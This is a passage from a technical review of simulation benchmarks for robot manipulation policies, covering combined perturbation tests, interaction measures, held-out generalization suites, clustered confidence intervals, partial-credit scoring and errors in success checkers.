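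But a policy with a low average error can still fail the task. Suppose a demonstration has 300 steps. Policy A has an error of 0.01 at 297 of them and 0.5 at the three steps where the gripper should close, while policy B has an error of 0.02 throughout. A has the lower validation loss, with an average of about 0.015, but it may never pick up the object. The loss also counts a good route as an error if it differs from the one the person took. And it measures actions only in situations that people reached, so it can't show whether the policy recovers from its own mistakes.

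In the 2021 study that introduced robomimic, a software framework for learning from demonstrations, Mandlekar and colleagues found that the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss could perform much worse in rollouts than the best checkpoint from the same training run.

Choosing a checkpoint by rollout success avoids the mismatch between matching actions and completing the task, but the choice still depends on the conditions in which the rollouts are run. In Li and colleagues' RL runs on ManiSkill, held-out success fluctuated between checkpoints and did not rise steadily with success in training conditions. A developer who cares about new conditions therefore has to choose the checkpoint under such conditions and keep other new conditions for the final test, as with LIBERO's starting states. The alternative is to fix the stopping point in advance, as Luo and colleagues did by reporting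 the policy from round 40 of every run.

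## Paired tests of several perturbations at once on LIBERO

Most of the LIBERO tests so far change one condition at a time, but a robot in a kitchen may face a shifted camera, dimmer light and a reworded request together. The success rate under that combination wouldn't by itself show whether one change caused the failures or several tolerable changes added up. To separate these cases, Sawada and Kasahara (2026, *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*) ran each perturbation alone and then all of them together, from the same starting states.

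### Seven rollouts from each starting state

The LIBERO-CTRL benchmark uses 10 of the 50 official starting states for each of LIBERO's 40 tasks. Each of these 400 configurations has a fixed setting for each of six perturbations: camera position, lighting, the arm's starting pose, image quality, errors in carrying out commands, and paraphrasing of the instruction. A policy attempts every configuration seven times, once under each perturbation alone and once under all six together, with the same settings.

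Each change is divided by a scale for that parameter, such as 3.48 degrees for the camera's angle around the scene. The combined size of the changes within one perturbation is 2, 4 or 8 of these units, depending on which of the three severity levels is used. At the highest level, a perturbation that changed only the camera's angle would move it about 28 degrees. Paraphrases have no such scale, so each higher level only rewrites more of the sentence.

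Pairing helps attribute a failure because the two rollouts differ only in the perturbation. Suppose a policy puts the salad dressing in the basket from one starting state, then fails from the same state after the camera moves. If the policy is deterministic, the camera change caused the failure. But three of the six policies tested (π0.5, SmolVLA and VLA-JEPA) choose their actions partly at random, so one such failure could be due to chance.

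A failure under all six perturbations at once is harder to trace. If the robot also fails with only the camera moved, that change is enough to explain the failure. If it succeeds under each of the six changes separately, some combination must be responsible, but LIBERO-CTRL tests none of the 56 combinations of two to five perturbations.

### Failures that appear only in combination

Sawada and Kasahara call it an emergent failure when a configuration passes all six single tests and fails the joint one. The reverse, a joint success after at least one single failure, is a compensated success. Their published rates imply these counts for VLA-JEPA, a VLA that also learns to predict future states, at the mildest level:

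| | Joint success | Joint failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed all six single tests | 313 | 39 | 352 |
| Failed at least one | 35 | 13 | 48 |

Emergent failures make up 39 of the 52 joint failures, or 75%, largely because 88% of all configurations had passed every single-perturbation test. Failure rates better show how well those tests predicted joint failure. Configurations that had passed all of them failed the joint test 11% of the time, compared with 27% for those that had failed at least one. The single-perturbation tests therefore gave some warning, though they missed most of the joint failures.

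The two kinds of change can cancel out. At the middle level, OpenVLA-OFT had 54 emergent failures and 55 compensated successes, so its joint success rate was only 0.25 percentage points above the share of configurations that passed all six single tests, even though the outcome changed for 27% of configurations.

The 95% interval for that 0.25-point difference runs from −6.0 to 6.5 points. Sawada and Kasahara computed it with a cluster bootstrap, which draws 40 tasks at random with replacement, keeps all ten configurations of each, recomputes the difference, and repeats this 4,000 times. Drawing whole tasks accounts for the tendency of rollouts of the same task to succeed or fail together. Treating the 400 configurations as independent, as the paired significance test for published scores does within each task, would give a narrower margin of about 5.1 points.

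The interval excluded zero in 10 of the 18 combinations of policy and severity. VLA-JEPA at the middle severity level had the most changed outcomes, with 91 emergent failures and 47 compensated successes, a net loss of 11 points.

### How many of the changes are chance

Sawada and Kasahara repeated every perturbed rollout for the three policies that sample their actions. The rates of emergent failure and compensated success moved by at most 2.75 points. They conclude that policy randomness doesn't simply explain the patterns, but stable rates don't show this, because pure chance would also produce them.

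Suppose the perturbations had no effect and VLA-JEPA succeeded in each rollout independently with probability 97.6%, its unperturbed success rate. It would pass all six single tests on 0.976⁶, or 86%, of configurations. About 13% of configurations would count as compensated successes and 2% as emergent failures, and a second run would give nearly the same percentages but on different configurations. Compensated successes would be more common because each configuration has six chances to fail a single test and only one to fail the joint test.

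VLA-JEPA's actual rates at the mildest level were 8.75% compensated and 9.75% emergent. Chance could explain all the compensated successes. If the policy had still succeeded at its unperturbed rate, though, chance would not have produced this many emergent failures, so the combination did make the tasks harder. A more direct check would count how often the same configuration changes outcome when only the random seed changes, and the repeated rollouts contain the data to do this.

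OpenVLA-OFT uses no random sampling, so this objection doesn't apply to its 109 changed outcomes. But the 2026 audit showed that a rounding difference between two processors can turn a success into a failure. Some of the changed outcomes may therefore come from rollouts that were already close to failing, where almost any disturbance would have changed the result.

### Predicting the joint score from single scores

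Published success rates for single perturbations don't determine the success rate under several at once, even if the perturbations don't interact. A policy that succeeds 75% of the time under each of two changes may fail on the same quarter of the starting states both times, or on two different quarters. The share of starting states on which it succeeds under both changes, tested separately, could be anywhere from 50% to 75%. Multiplying the two rates gives 56%, which is correct only if the failures are independent.

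Sawada and Kasahara found that five of the six policies passed all six single tests on more configurations than would be expected from multiplying each policy's six success rates. The excess was 4.6 points for OpenVLA-OFT at the mildest level. Different perturbations evidently tend to make a policy fail on the same configurations.

Part of this excess arises because multiplying the six success rates counts the policy's ordinary failures six times. OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 96.7% of unperturbed rollouts, so even if all six perturbations were harmless, the predicted rate would be 0.967⁶, or 82%. Multiplying the retained shares, as in the Factor World example, counts ordinary failures only once and raises the prediction for OpenVLA-OFT by a factor of 1.18.

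Sawada and Kasahara's results show that a very low score on one perturbation is a reliable warning of failure in the joint test. Without perturbations, PredVLA, which has only 0.68 million parameters, beats SmolVLA by 79.3% to 76.4%. But paraphrases alone make its success rate collapse, and at the middle level it never succeeds in the joint test, while SmolVLA succeeds in at least 5.5% of configurations. Sawada and Kasahara don't test whether scores on single perturbations preserve the ranking of policies in the joint test, and this is still an open question for policies without such a weakness.

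### The interaction measure in LIBERO-Plus

Fei and colleagues had already tested pairs of perturbations on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 rollouts for each single change and each pair. Let s₁₀ be the success rate with only the first change, s₀₁ with only the second, s₁₁ with both and s₀₀ with neither. They imagine equal numbers of rollouts under the four conditions and look only at the successes. Among these, the measure is the covariance between the presence of the first change and the presence of the second. After some algebra it becomes

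Δ = (s₁₁ × s₀₀ − s₁₀ × s₀₁) / (s₀₀ + s₁₀ + s₀₁ + s₁₁)²

The denominator is always positive, so the sign depends only on s₁₁ × s₀₀ − s₁₀ × s₀₁. Zero means the two effects multiply, and a negative value means the pair does more damage than multiplying the separate effects would predict.

If s₀₀ = 0.97, s₁₀ = 0.60 and s₀₁ = 0.80, multiplication predicts a joint rate of 0.60 × 0.80 / 0.97, or 0.495. If the observed rate is 0.40, the numerator is 0.388 − 0.480 = −0.092 and the denominator is 2.77², so Δ is about −0.012. The observed rate is 9.5 percentage points below the prediction, but Δ is so small that the shortfall is easier to see by comparing the two rates.

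The next table makes that comparison for five of the 15 pairs, using 97.1% as the unperturbed rate.

| Pair | Each alone | Predicted together | Observed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background and camera | 85.8%, 57.3% | 50.6% | 37.7% |
| Background and image noise | 85.8%, 71.5% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| Light and camera | 82.1%, 57.3% | 48.4% | 39.7% |
| Camera and robot pose | 57.3%, 39.1% | 23.1% | 19.1% |
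| Layout and light | 71.8%, 82.1% | 60.7% | 57.2% |

All 15 pairs fall below the prediction. A new background lowers OpenVLA-OFT's score by 11 points on its own, but by almost 20 when the camera has already moved. In Factor World, most pairs did about as much damage as the harder change alone. That pattern would give 57.3% here instead of 37.7%. A change that looks harmless when tested alone can therefore have a large effect when combined with another.

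Fei and colleagues report that 12 of the 15 interactions are significant at the 5% level. Their chi-square test compares only the counts of successes and overstates the random variation in success rates. With the usual standard error for four independent rates, all 15 would be significant. But both calculations assume that the 2,000 rollouts are independent, and results from the same task usually aren't, so the weaker interactions are less certain than either calculation suggests.

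What counts as an interaction also depends on the baseline. If the absolute drops for camera and robot pose added up, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate would be slightly below zero. The observed 19.1% is well above that, but lower than multiplying the two effects would predict.

### What severity levels add

Testing a perturbation at only one strength can't show whether a policy declines gradually or holds up until a threshold and then collapses. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured success at five strengths for each of eleven changes to the robot's hardware and set-up, such as a bumped camera or a worn gripper pad. They tested nine VLAs with 500 rollouts per condition. The table averages results over all eleven changes and the eight policies tested on every suite, and includes two of the changes to illustrate scale.

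| Level | Scene camera turned by | Robot base moved by | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | | | 93.2% |
| 1 | 2° | 1 cm | 91.4% |
| 2 | 5° | 2 cm | 84.5% |
| 3 | 10° | 5 cm | 76.7% |
| 4 | 15° | 10 cm | 59.1% |
| 5 | 25° | 15 cm | 50.9% |

The most damaging change depends on the level. At level 3 it is a new camera position, with 44.8% success. At level 4 it is a change in how often the robot receives commands, with 15.3% success, and at level 5 it is a miscalibration between camera and arm. The command-rate levels are 25, 10, 50, 5 and 100 commands per second, compared with 20 in training, so they aren't ordered by difficulty. At level 4, with 5 commands per second, the arm has longer to act on each command and overshoots. In one sequence that Cui and colleagues replayed, it covered about 64% of each requested movement instead of the usual 17%.

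When success drops steeply, evaluators need to check that the task is still possible. Cui and colleagues found that in about 5% of the rollouts with a changed camera, an object needed for the goal never appeared in the image. This can't explain the worst results, because OpenVLA-OFT fell to 23% success on LIBERO-Goal after a large camera move that kept every relevant object visible.

Their interval for the average at level 3 is twelve times wider when they account for clustering by resampling whole tasks (74.2% to 78.9%) than when they treat the 168,000 rollouts as independent (76.5% to 76.9%).

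LIBERO-Plus also has five levels, but Fei and colleagues assigned each test task's level by how many of four policies had solved it, not by the strength of the perturbation. Those four policies' average success must therefore fall from 100% at level 1 to zero at level 5, whatever the perturbation.

### LIBERO-MOR and a suspicious first step

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, tested seven VLAs on 22 perturbations at three strengths, with 200 rollouts for each. The success rates include several quite different curves:

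| Policy and perturbation | Clean | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, motion blur | 97.0% | 65.0% | 34.5% | 0.5% |
| TBD-VLA, motion blur | 95.5% | 65.5% | 66.5% | 64.5% |
| π0.5, delayed actions | 97.0% | 72.5% | 63.5% | 35.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, irrelevant clauses added to the instruction | 92.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| π0.5, image noise | 97.0% | 74.0% | 71.5% | 70.0% |
| π0.5, extra objects | 97.0% | 75.5% | 82.0% | 93.0% |

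Adding a single irrelevant clause to the instruction makes OpenVLA-OFT fail almost completely, so we learn nothing more about that policy by testing more clauses. With delayed actions, however, all seven policies get worse as the delay grows from one step to five.

For some perturbations, the first drop seems implausibly large. π0.5's success rate falls by 23 points under the mild image noise, which has a standard deviation of 1% of the brightness range and which a person would barely notice. It falls by about as much under JPEG compression at quality 90. Contrary to what one would expect, success rises as more extra objects are added, from 75.5% with one to 93% with five.

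A time limit may be part of the explanation. Chen and colleagues state a limit of 220 steps for every rollout, whereas Sawada and Kasahara allow 520 on LIBERO-Long. If the shorter limit had made the ten long tasks fail in the perturbed rollouts but not in the clean ones, π0.5 would have dropped from 97% to about 73% even if the perturbations had no effect, which is close to many of its mild results. The explanation is incomplete, because the stated limit also applies to clean rollouts, and π0.5 could not have scored 93% with five extra objects if all the long tasks had failed. Until someone reruns the mild conditions with the usual limits, the change from mild to strong is safer evidence than the change from clean to mild.

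π0.5 averages 62.7% over all perturbations and strengths, 34 points below its clean score, but perhaps two thirds of that loss already appears under changes that should have almost no effect.

### Faults that the camera cannot see

Some hardware faults leave the image unchanged at first. If someone miscalibrates the camera relative to the arm, for example, every movement may go off at an angle. With an error of 10 degrees, a 10-centimetre reach ends about 1.7 centimetres to the side. To test whether training on visual perturbations helps with such faults, Cui and colleagues compared OpenVLA-OFT with the version that Fei and colleagues had trained further on LIBERO-Plus data. The table averages each policy's success over all five strengths.

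| Fault | Visible in the images | OpenVLA-OFT | Trained further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene camera turned | yes | 70.1% | 86.7% |
| Scene camera moved | yes | 59.0% | 78.7% |
| Wrist camera moved | yes | 73.0% | 72.3% |
| Robot base moved | yes | 58.9% | 60.8% |
| Movements rotated | no | 67.3% | 66.3% |
| Different command rate | no | 66.1% | 65.3% |

The extra training helped when the scene camera changed but made no real difference to the two invisible faults. It also didn't help with changes to the wrist camera or the robot's base, even though those changes are visible. The benefit therefore depended on whether the training data contained the change, and visibility mattered only because the added data varied what the scene camera sees. That data contained no new movements, so it couldn't teach the policy to correct a movement that goes wrong.

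The tasks are still possible with rotated movements. When Cui and colleagues replayed human demonstrations with the opposite rotation applied, the replays succeeded about as often as usual. The rotation barely affected one policy, X-VLA, which had 96.8% success compared with 97.6% unperturbed. X-VLA outputs the position the hand should reach, while most of the others output the next small movement. Cui and colleagues suggest that a fixed target lets the arm keep correcting the remaining error. But the policies also differ in training data, so the comparison doesn't establish that the type of output is the cause. When the scene camera moved, X-VLA's success fell to 29.5%.

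The two benchmarks give different results for errors in the arm's reported position. In LIBERO-RIG, adding noise to the report barely lowered success rates on average. In LIBERO-MOR, π0.5's success rate fell from 68.5% with mild noise in the reported hand position to 31.0% with strong noise. Yet π0.5 still succeeded in 70.5% of LIBERO-MOR rollouts when it received no report, so it shouldn't be so sensitive to errors in the report.

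The noise in LIBERO-MOR may have reached the controller, the program that moves the arm, as well as the policy. Cui and colleagues tested noise in each with OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Spatial. Noise of 2 centimetres in the report the policy receives had no clear effect, but the same noise in the controller's estimate cut success to 47%. A real sensor fault would probably affect both the policy and the controller.

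### Combined factors in VLA-GAUGE

*VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 VLAs under three combinations of perturbations. It groups the perturbations by whether they affect the images, the spatial arrangement or the execution of movements. The policies' average robustness score fell from 16.5 for a combination within one group to 2.9 for one that covered all three, and no policy ranked first under every combination.

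These scores are weaker evidence about the effect of combining perturbations than they seem. The same policies averaged only 22.3% on VLA-GAUGE's unperturbed tasks, which are new to them, so perturbations had little room to lower their scores. Xiao and colleagues also chose the combinations after measuring how sensitive policies were to each factor, so the fall from 16.5 to 2.9 may reflect which factors they chose as well as how many groups the factors came from.

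They then fine-tuned π0.5 and tested it on held-out scenarios under one combination of perturbations. Training on VLA-GAUGE data raised the robustness score by 31.8 points, compared with 10.9 for LIBERO-Plus data that varied one factor at a time, even though the VLA-GAUGE set had fewer demonstrations. This is some evidence that developers should train on combinations if they expect combinations in use. But the VLA-GAUGE training scenarios also came from the same pool as the test scenarios, a pool of scenarios that every policy had initially failed. Training on single-factor versions of those scenarios would show how much of the advantage comes from combining the factors.

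### Rollouts that still succeed

A perturbation can also make the motion worse in rollouts that still succeed, as with the dropped bowl that Higham and colleagues described. Researchers can measure this by the number of steps, the length of the hand's path or the number of repeated grasps.

Comparing the average length of successful rollouts with and without a perturbation can mislead, because the perturbation also changes which rollouts succeed. Suppose a policy succeeds from every starting state, taking 100 steps from the easy half and 160 from the hard half. Moving the camera adds 20 steps to every easy rollout and makes every hard one fail. The average successful rollout then drops from 130 steps to 120, so the robot appears to work faster even though every rollout either slowed down or failed.

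Paired starting states remove much of this error. If researchers compare only the states from which the robot succeeds both with and without the perturbation, the robot in the example takes 100 steps without it and 120 with it, which is the true slowdown for those states. This comparison still leaves out the hard states, where the perturbation did the most damage, so researchers need to report the success rate alongside it. If a policy acts partly at random, luck also affects which states are included, and reducing its influence would take several rollouts per state.

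## LIBERO-X, MESA, RoboLab and LIBERO-Gen: benchmarks built with a gap between training and test

LIBERO-PRO, LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-CTRL all add perturbations to a benchmark with narrow training data, so a low score may reflect the demonstrations as much as the policy. Four benchmarks from 2026, LIBERO-X, MESA, RoboLab and LIBERO-Gen, deliberately set how far the test differs from the training data. They differ most in who chooses that data. *LIBERO-X* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues) and *MESA* (Wilcox, Chang and colleagues) supply the demonstrations used to fine-tune every policy, while *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues) uses simulation to test policies trained on data from physical robots.

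| | LIBERO-X | MESA | RoboLab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 2,520 human demonstrations of 600 tasks | 7,000 generated demonstrations of 70 tasks | Physical-robot demonstrations from DROID |
| Held out | Positions, layouts, objects, phrasings | Positions, objects, categories, task combinations | All simulated scenes, but overlap in tasks is unknown |
| How difficulty rises | Five levels, each adding a change | Four separate test suites | Number of subtasks plus the hardest skill |
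| Policies tested | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Success of π0.5, the best policy | 65.2% at Level 1, 18.0% at Level 5 | 62.8% on training tasks, 26.4% on new categories | 28.0% |

### LIBERO-X: one change on top of another

The LIBERO-X demonstrations come from people who steered a simulated arm in virtual reality. Each scene has six tasks on average, so the scene alone rarely reveals what the robot should do. Each test level keeps the changes from the levels before it:

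- Level 1 moves the objects slightly from their training positions.
- Level 2 spreads them more widely.
- Level 3 rearranges the scene, for example by swapping the target with another object, and adds irrelevant objects.
- Level 4 changes colours, textures and sizes, and brings in lookalikes and new kinds of target.
- Level 5 rewords the instruction.

One training task is to place a green bowl to the right of a bowl drainer. At Level 4, the robot has to place tomato sauce there instead. The drainer and the destination are familiar, but the tomato sauce isn't in the training set and needs a different grasp, and the layout has changed. Level 5 keeps these changes and puts the instruction in the passive voice.

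| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 65.2% | 53.2% | 36.0% | 24.1% | 18.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 43.3% | 32.9% | 18.7% | 13.3% | 9.7% |
| X-VLA | 30.1% | 22.6% | 10.3% | 6.0% | 4.1% |
| π0 | 29.4% | 21.9% | 11.0% | 7.6% | 5.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 29.0% | 17.6% | 8.8% | 6.4% | 4.2% |
| Average | 39.4% | 29.6% | 17.0% | 11.5% | 8.2% |

Rewording lowers the average success rate by 3.3 percentage points from 11.5%, a relative loss of 28%. Wang and colleagues call the drop modest, but it is slightly larger in relative terms than the 25% loss when the objects spread out at Level 2. Because the changes accumulate, the benchmark also can't measure how much rewording would matter in a familiar scene.

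Level 1 test scenes closely resemble the training scenes, so the low scores there need another explanation. The policies had only about four demonstrations per task, compared with 50 in LIBERO. They also had only 1.1 times the average human completion time to finish each task. Wang and colleagues publish results for other limits too. On Level 1 tasks that only involve placing objects, π0.5 succeeds 45.4% of the time when it gets exactly the human time, 65.8% under the standard limit, and 81.2% with no limit. GR00T's lead over X-VLA on these tasks shrinks from 12.6 points under the standard limit to 6.1 without one, so part of its lead comes from speed.

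Wang and colleagues also tested a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on the LIBERO-Plus trajectories. It scored 0.9% at Level 1, while the version trained on LIBERO-X scored 29.0%. They conclude that the diversity of the trajectories matters more than their number. The comparison can't establish this, because only one version was trained on the LIBERO-X tasks. A fairer test would be to train both on the same 600 tasks and vary only the diversity of the demonstrations for each task.

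### MESA: separate gaps from one training set

Wilcox and colleagues recorded 1,125 human demonstrations and used a program to generate many more from them. The program cuts a demonstration into parts, such as grasping an apple, and shifts each part to match the object's new position. It can also join parts from different tasks. The resulting training set, MESA-70, has 100 demonstrations of each of 70 tasks, such as putting a lemon on a plate.

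Every scene contains the objects for several of these tasks, so a policy has to use the instruction. When Wilcox and colleagues gave π0.5 instructions drawn at random from the benchmark, its success on the training tasks fell from 62.8% to 1.6%. By contrast, a retrieval method that received no instruction succeeded in 99.6% of rollouts on LIBERO-Object.

The next table gives success rates from 50 rollouts per task. MESA reports one average for new combinations of familiar subtasks. The table uses the published results for each task to give separate averages for tasks with the same structure as the training tasks and tasks with a new structure.

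| | Training tasks | New positions | New versions of objects | New combination, familiar structure | New combination, new structure | New categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 62.8% | 68.6% | 55.4% | 65.3% | 18.8% | 26.4% |
| π0-FAST | 46.5% | 53.6% | 39.1% | 45.3% | 4.3% | 8.4% |
| π0 | 43.1% | 42.2% | 34.0% | 43.8% | 3.0% | 11.6% |
| π0's design, no robot pretraining | 30.7% | 35.0% | 22.7% | 29.3% | 0.3% | 7.7% |
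| GR00T N1.6 | 25.0% | 23.2% | 22.7% | 24.7% | 0.5% | 14.1% |

The columns cover different tasks, so subtracting one from another can mislead. On the ten tasks in the position suite, GR00T succeeds 46.0% of the time with familiar positions and loses 22.8 points when objects move. Subtracting the columns gives a loss of less than 2 points because those ten tasks are easier than average. On the same ten tasks, π0.5 falls from 73.0% to 68.6%, a drop of 4.4 points with a margin of error of about 5.6.

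The position test is also milder than it sounds. Three objects, including a tomato, start in one half of the table during training and in the other half during the test. But other objects can start anywhere on the table in training, so the policies have practised reaching into both halves and only have to combine a known object with a known area. This may be why π0.5 does so much better here than on LIBERO-PRO, where its success rate fell to 38% when objects moved.

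On new combinations that keep a familiar task structure, all five policies score within 3 points of their average on the training tasks. When the structure changes, success rates fall sharply. π0.5 puts fish in the pan in 72% of rollouts and garlic in 78%, so it should manage both more than half the time if it could do one after the other. Given the instruction "put the fish and garlic in the pan", it failed in all 50 attempts. Every pick-and-place demonstration in training ended after one object, so the policy may have learned to stop there.

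The smallest change from a training task to a held-out one is in the dish drainer task. Training includes "put the cup in the right side of the dish drainer", and the test changes "right" to "left". Other training tasks put a mug and a plate on the left side, so only the pairing of the cup with the left side is new. π0.5 succeeds in 62% of rollouts on the training task and 34% on the new one, a drop of 28 points with a margin of error of about 19 points. Part of the drop may be because the left side is harder, since π0.5 succeeds with the mug there only 48% of the time.

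Wilcox and colleagues also measure how often a policy completes the wrong task. If S is the success rate and D the share of rollouts that complete some other possible task instead, the language-following rate is

L = S / (S + D)

For π0.5, L is 87.6% on the training tasks and 44.1% on new categories. These values imply that it completes the wrong task in about 9% of rollouts with familiar objects and 34% with unfamiliar ones. For example, when told to put a beet in a pot, it may well pick up a familiar object instead. L excludes rollouts in which the robot completes no task, which are about 40% of those with new categories. The robot may have dropped the right object in some of these and reached for the wrong one in others.

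More training data widened the gap between π0.5's success on the training tasks and on new categories. As the number of demonstrations per task rose from 10 to 100, success rose from 53.5% to 62.8% on the training tasks but fell from 32.1% to 26.4% on new categories. Chance variation between rollouts would not explain a fall this large, but there was only one training run at each size. Wilcox and colleagues suggest that further fine-tuning may erode what π0.5 learned in pretraining. A developer who compared the versions only on the training tasks would have chosen the one that does worse with unfamiliar objects.

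Adding more varied tasks did not solve the problem either. Wilcox and colleagues added ten demonstrations of each of 736 other tasks and trained for the same number of steps. π0.5's success rate on new categories was 23.0%, no better than before. The exception was π0's success rate with new object positions, which rose from 42.2% to 54.4%. That gain is about twice its margin of error, though Wilcox and colleagues describe the overall benefit as negligible.

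### RoboLab: testing policies trained on physical robots

A policy tested in RoboLab has never trained in the simulator. Yang and colleagues took five policies fine-tuned on DROID and ran them on 120 simulated tasks, with the same type of arm, gripper and cameras as in DROID and an office-like background to match. They rate each task as

difficulty = number of subtasks + weight of the hardest skill

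The weight is 0 for recognising an object, 1 for spatial reasoning, 2 for reasoning about procedure and 3 for dynamic tasks such as turning an object over. A total of up to 2 counts as simple, 3 or 4 as moderate, and 5 or more as complex. Unlike the levels in LIBERO-Plus, this rating doesn't depend on which policies failed.

| | All tasks | Simple | Moderate | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 28.0% | 29.7% | 31.5% | 13.5% |
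| π0-FAST | 15.5% | 20.2% | 13.3% | 2.9% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 7.2% | 8.8% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| π0 | 5.0% | 7.2% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| PaliGemma-based policy | 3.4% | 3.4% | 4.9% | 0.0% |

Complex tasks are the hardest for every policy, but π0.5 does no worse on moderate tasks than on simple ones. The formula describes what a task should demand, which a designer can easily misjudge. For example, π0.5 succeeds in 65.7% of rollouts involving counting but only 23.8% of those involving colour. Perhaps counting is easier because a request for two of several identical objects leaves fewer ways to choose wrongly.

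One RoboLab task is to put a red bowl into a grey bin. We don't know the nearest training task in DROID, which may contain many demonstrations of bowls going into bins, or none with this pair of objects. The images differ because the test scenes are rendered and the training scenes were filmed. If a policy fails, the cause may be an unfamiliar task, an unfamiliar arrangement or the look of the simulator, and we can't tell which from the score.

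The published percentages are consistent with ten rollouts of each task. A policy that succeeds in three of ten has a 95% Wilson interval of 11% to 60%, so a developer can learn little from the results for a single task. The overall success rate is more precise. Over 1,200 rollouts, π0.5's 28.0% has a margin of about 2.5 points if the rollouts are independent. If the policy either always succeeds or always fails on each task, there are effectively only 120 observations, and the margin is about 8 points. More rollouts per task would make the results for those tasks more precise, but only adding tasks would much improve the estimate of how the policy handles tasks in general.

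### Prescribed or open training data

When a benchmark prescribes the training data, researchers can isolate the effect of one part of a method. Two of MESA's policies have the same architecture and fine-tuning data, but only π0 was pretrained on robot demonstrations. Wilcox and colleagues credit this pretraining with a consistent advantage of 10 to 12 points across all suites, but their table shows 12.4 points on the training tasks, 7.2 with new positions and 3.9 on new categories. Robot pretraining evidently helps, but it helps least with objects that were missing from the fine-tuning data.

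A fair comparison between policies requires similar training as well as a shared dataset. In LIBERO-X, Wang and colleagues updated all of π0.5's parameters with batches of 256 examples, but trained π0 by updating only a small set of added parameters, with batches of 32. Both ran for 30,000 steps, so π0.5 processed eight times as many examples. π0.5 leads π0 by 35.8 points at Level 1 of LIBERO-X, compared with 19.7 on MESA's training tasks, where both were trained for the same number of steps with the same batch size. The benchmarks differ in other ways, but some of the larger lead on LIBERO-X may come from π0.5's more extensive training.

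Fixing the fine-tuning data also does not control for what was in the pretraining data. As with the red sink, a beet is new relative to MESA-70, but π0.5's pretraining data may have included one.

Open training data suits someone who wants to test a released policy without collecting demonstrations for the test. It also makes simulator-specific shortcuts less likely, provided that nobody trains in the simulator. SimplerEnv allows such training, and policies trained on demonstrations from beside its test positions achieved near-perfect scores. RoboLab's evaluation prevents this by using only policies trained on physical-robot data.

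The drawback is that a policy trained on open data may score high because the test tasks resemble its training data, or low because they differ greatly from it. Researchers could help check this by searching the training instructions for each test task's object, action and destination, and reporting how many demonstrations match all three, two or none. This search would miss differences in position and appearance, but readers could tell whether "bowl in bin" was a new task.

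### When every policy fails

A harder benchmark avoids saturation at 100%, but it can be so hard that all the policies tested fail every trial. On LIBERO-Industry, released in October 2026, π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA all have a success rate of 0%, which gives no way to rank them, although they differ widely on other benchmarks.

Policies with success rates near the floor of 0% are as hard to tell apart as policies near the ceiling of 100%. The random variation in a measured success rate depends on p(1 − p), where p is the true rate, and this is the same at 2% as at 98%. Distinguishing a 2% success rate from a 3% one therefore takes about 3,800 independent rollouts per policy, as it does for 97% and 98%. If two policies each fail in all 500 rollouts, the Wilson interval shows only that both true rates are probably below 0.8%. Adding perturbations can't help separate them, because their measured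 success rates are already zero.

A score near zero also doesn't show why a policy failed. In MESA, a diffusion policy trained from scratch succeeded in only 1.6% of rollouts on the training tasks. That result alone could equally have come from a software error or a real limitation of the policy. Wilcox and colleagues checked their implementation on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 LIBERO tasks, where it scored 90.7%. They then made the problem easier by training the policy on a single MESA task, putting a lime in a bowl. It succeeded 46% of the time with 1,000 demonstrations and 12% with 100, but never when training covered ten or more tasks. They found that the policy struggled to learn many varied tasks at once.

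### When partial credit helps

One way to compare policies whose success rates are at or near zero is to give credit for partial progress. RoboLab divides each pick-and-place subtask into events, such as grasping the object, holding it over the destination and dropping it, and averages the credit. On complex tasks, GR00T, π0 and the PaliGemma-based policy all have 0% success and score 0.12, 0.09 and 0.09. The scores barely separate these three, but they show more clearly than the success rates that π0-FAST is well ahead, with a score of 0.22 and a success rate of 2.9%.

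These scores are useful for comparing policies on the same tasks, but not for comparing different tasks. π0.5 scores higher on complex tasks (0.44) than on simple ones (0.39), although it succeeds less than half as often on the complex tasks. The scores include partial credit, so a robot that moves three of four objects earns most of the credit even though it fails the task.

A score for the whole scene has another weakness, because some of the goal may hold before the robot moves. On LIBERO-Industry, the three policies' scene-level progress scores lie near the value that the untouched scene already gives. Such a score is easier to read after a correction:

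progress made = (score − untouched score) / (1 − untouched score)

If a goal has five conditions and three of them hold at the start, a robot that does nothing scores 0.60. A policy that averages 0.62 has achieved only 5% of what remained to be done, although its score makes it look more than halfway to success. This percentage can be negative if the robot knocks something out of place.

Partial credit therefore helps when policies complete part of a task, an idle robot scores zero, and the task requires every credited step. If all the policies still score near zero after the correction, the benchmark needs easier tasks or better training data before it can compare them.

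### Checking the success checker

All of these scores depend on a program that decides whether the robot succeeded. In September 2026, an examination of RoboTwin's success checkers found that they reject valid executions and accept ones that break the instruction. Wang and colleagues had already found false acceptances in LIBERO, where an object could pass the test for "in" as soon as it crossed the edge of a container. Their stricter test also requires the object to lie close enough to the container's base.

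Checking only the final arrangement of objects can miss errors the robot made earlier. In one LIBERO-X rollout with an extended time limit, the robot had to put a large light grey bowl in a tray, but it put in another grey bowl and then a blue one before the right one. Wang and colleagues keep the time limit short partly to stop a policy from succeeding by trying every object. Yang and colleagues show a RoboLab rollout that counts as a success even though the robot also put the wrong object, an orange, in the bin. Their software also records wrong grasps, drops and collisions, so readers can see these errors alongside the success rate.

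A faulty checker distorts comparisons in a way that depends on its errors. Let a be the share of true successes it accepts and b the share of failures it accepts by mistake. Then

measured success = a × true success + b × (1 − true success)

If a and b stay the same under a perturbation, the measured drop is (a − b) times the true drop. With a = 0.90 and b = 0.05, a true fall from 80% to 50% is measured as a fall from 73% to 47.5%, or 25.5 points instead of 30. The policy still correctly appears to do worse under the perturbation.

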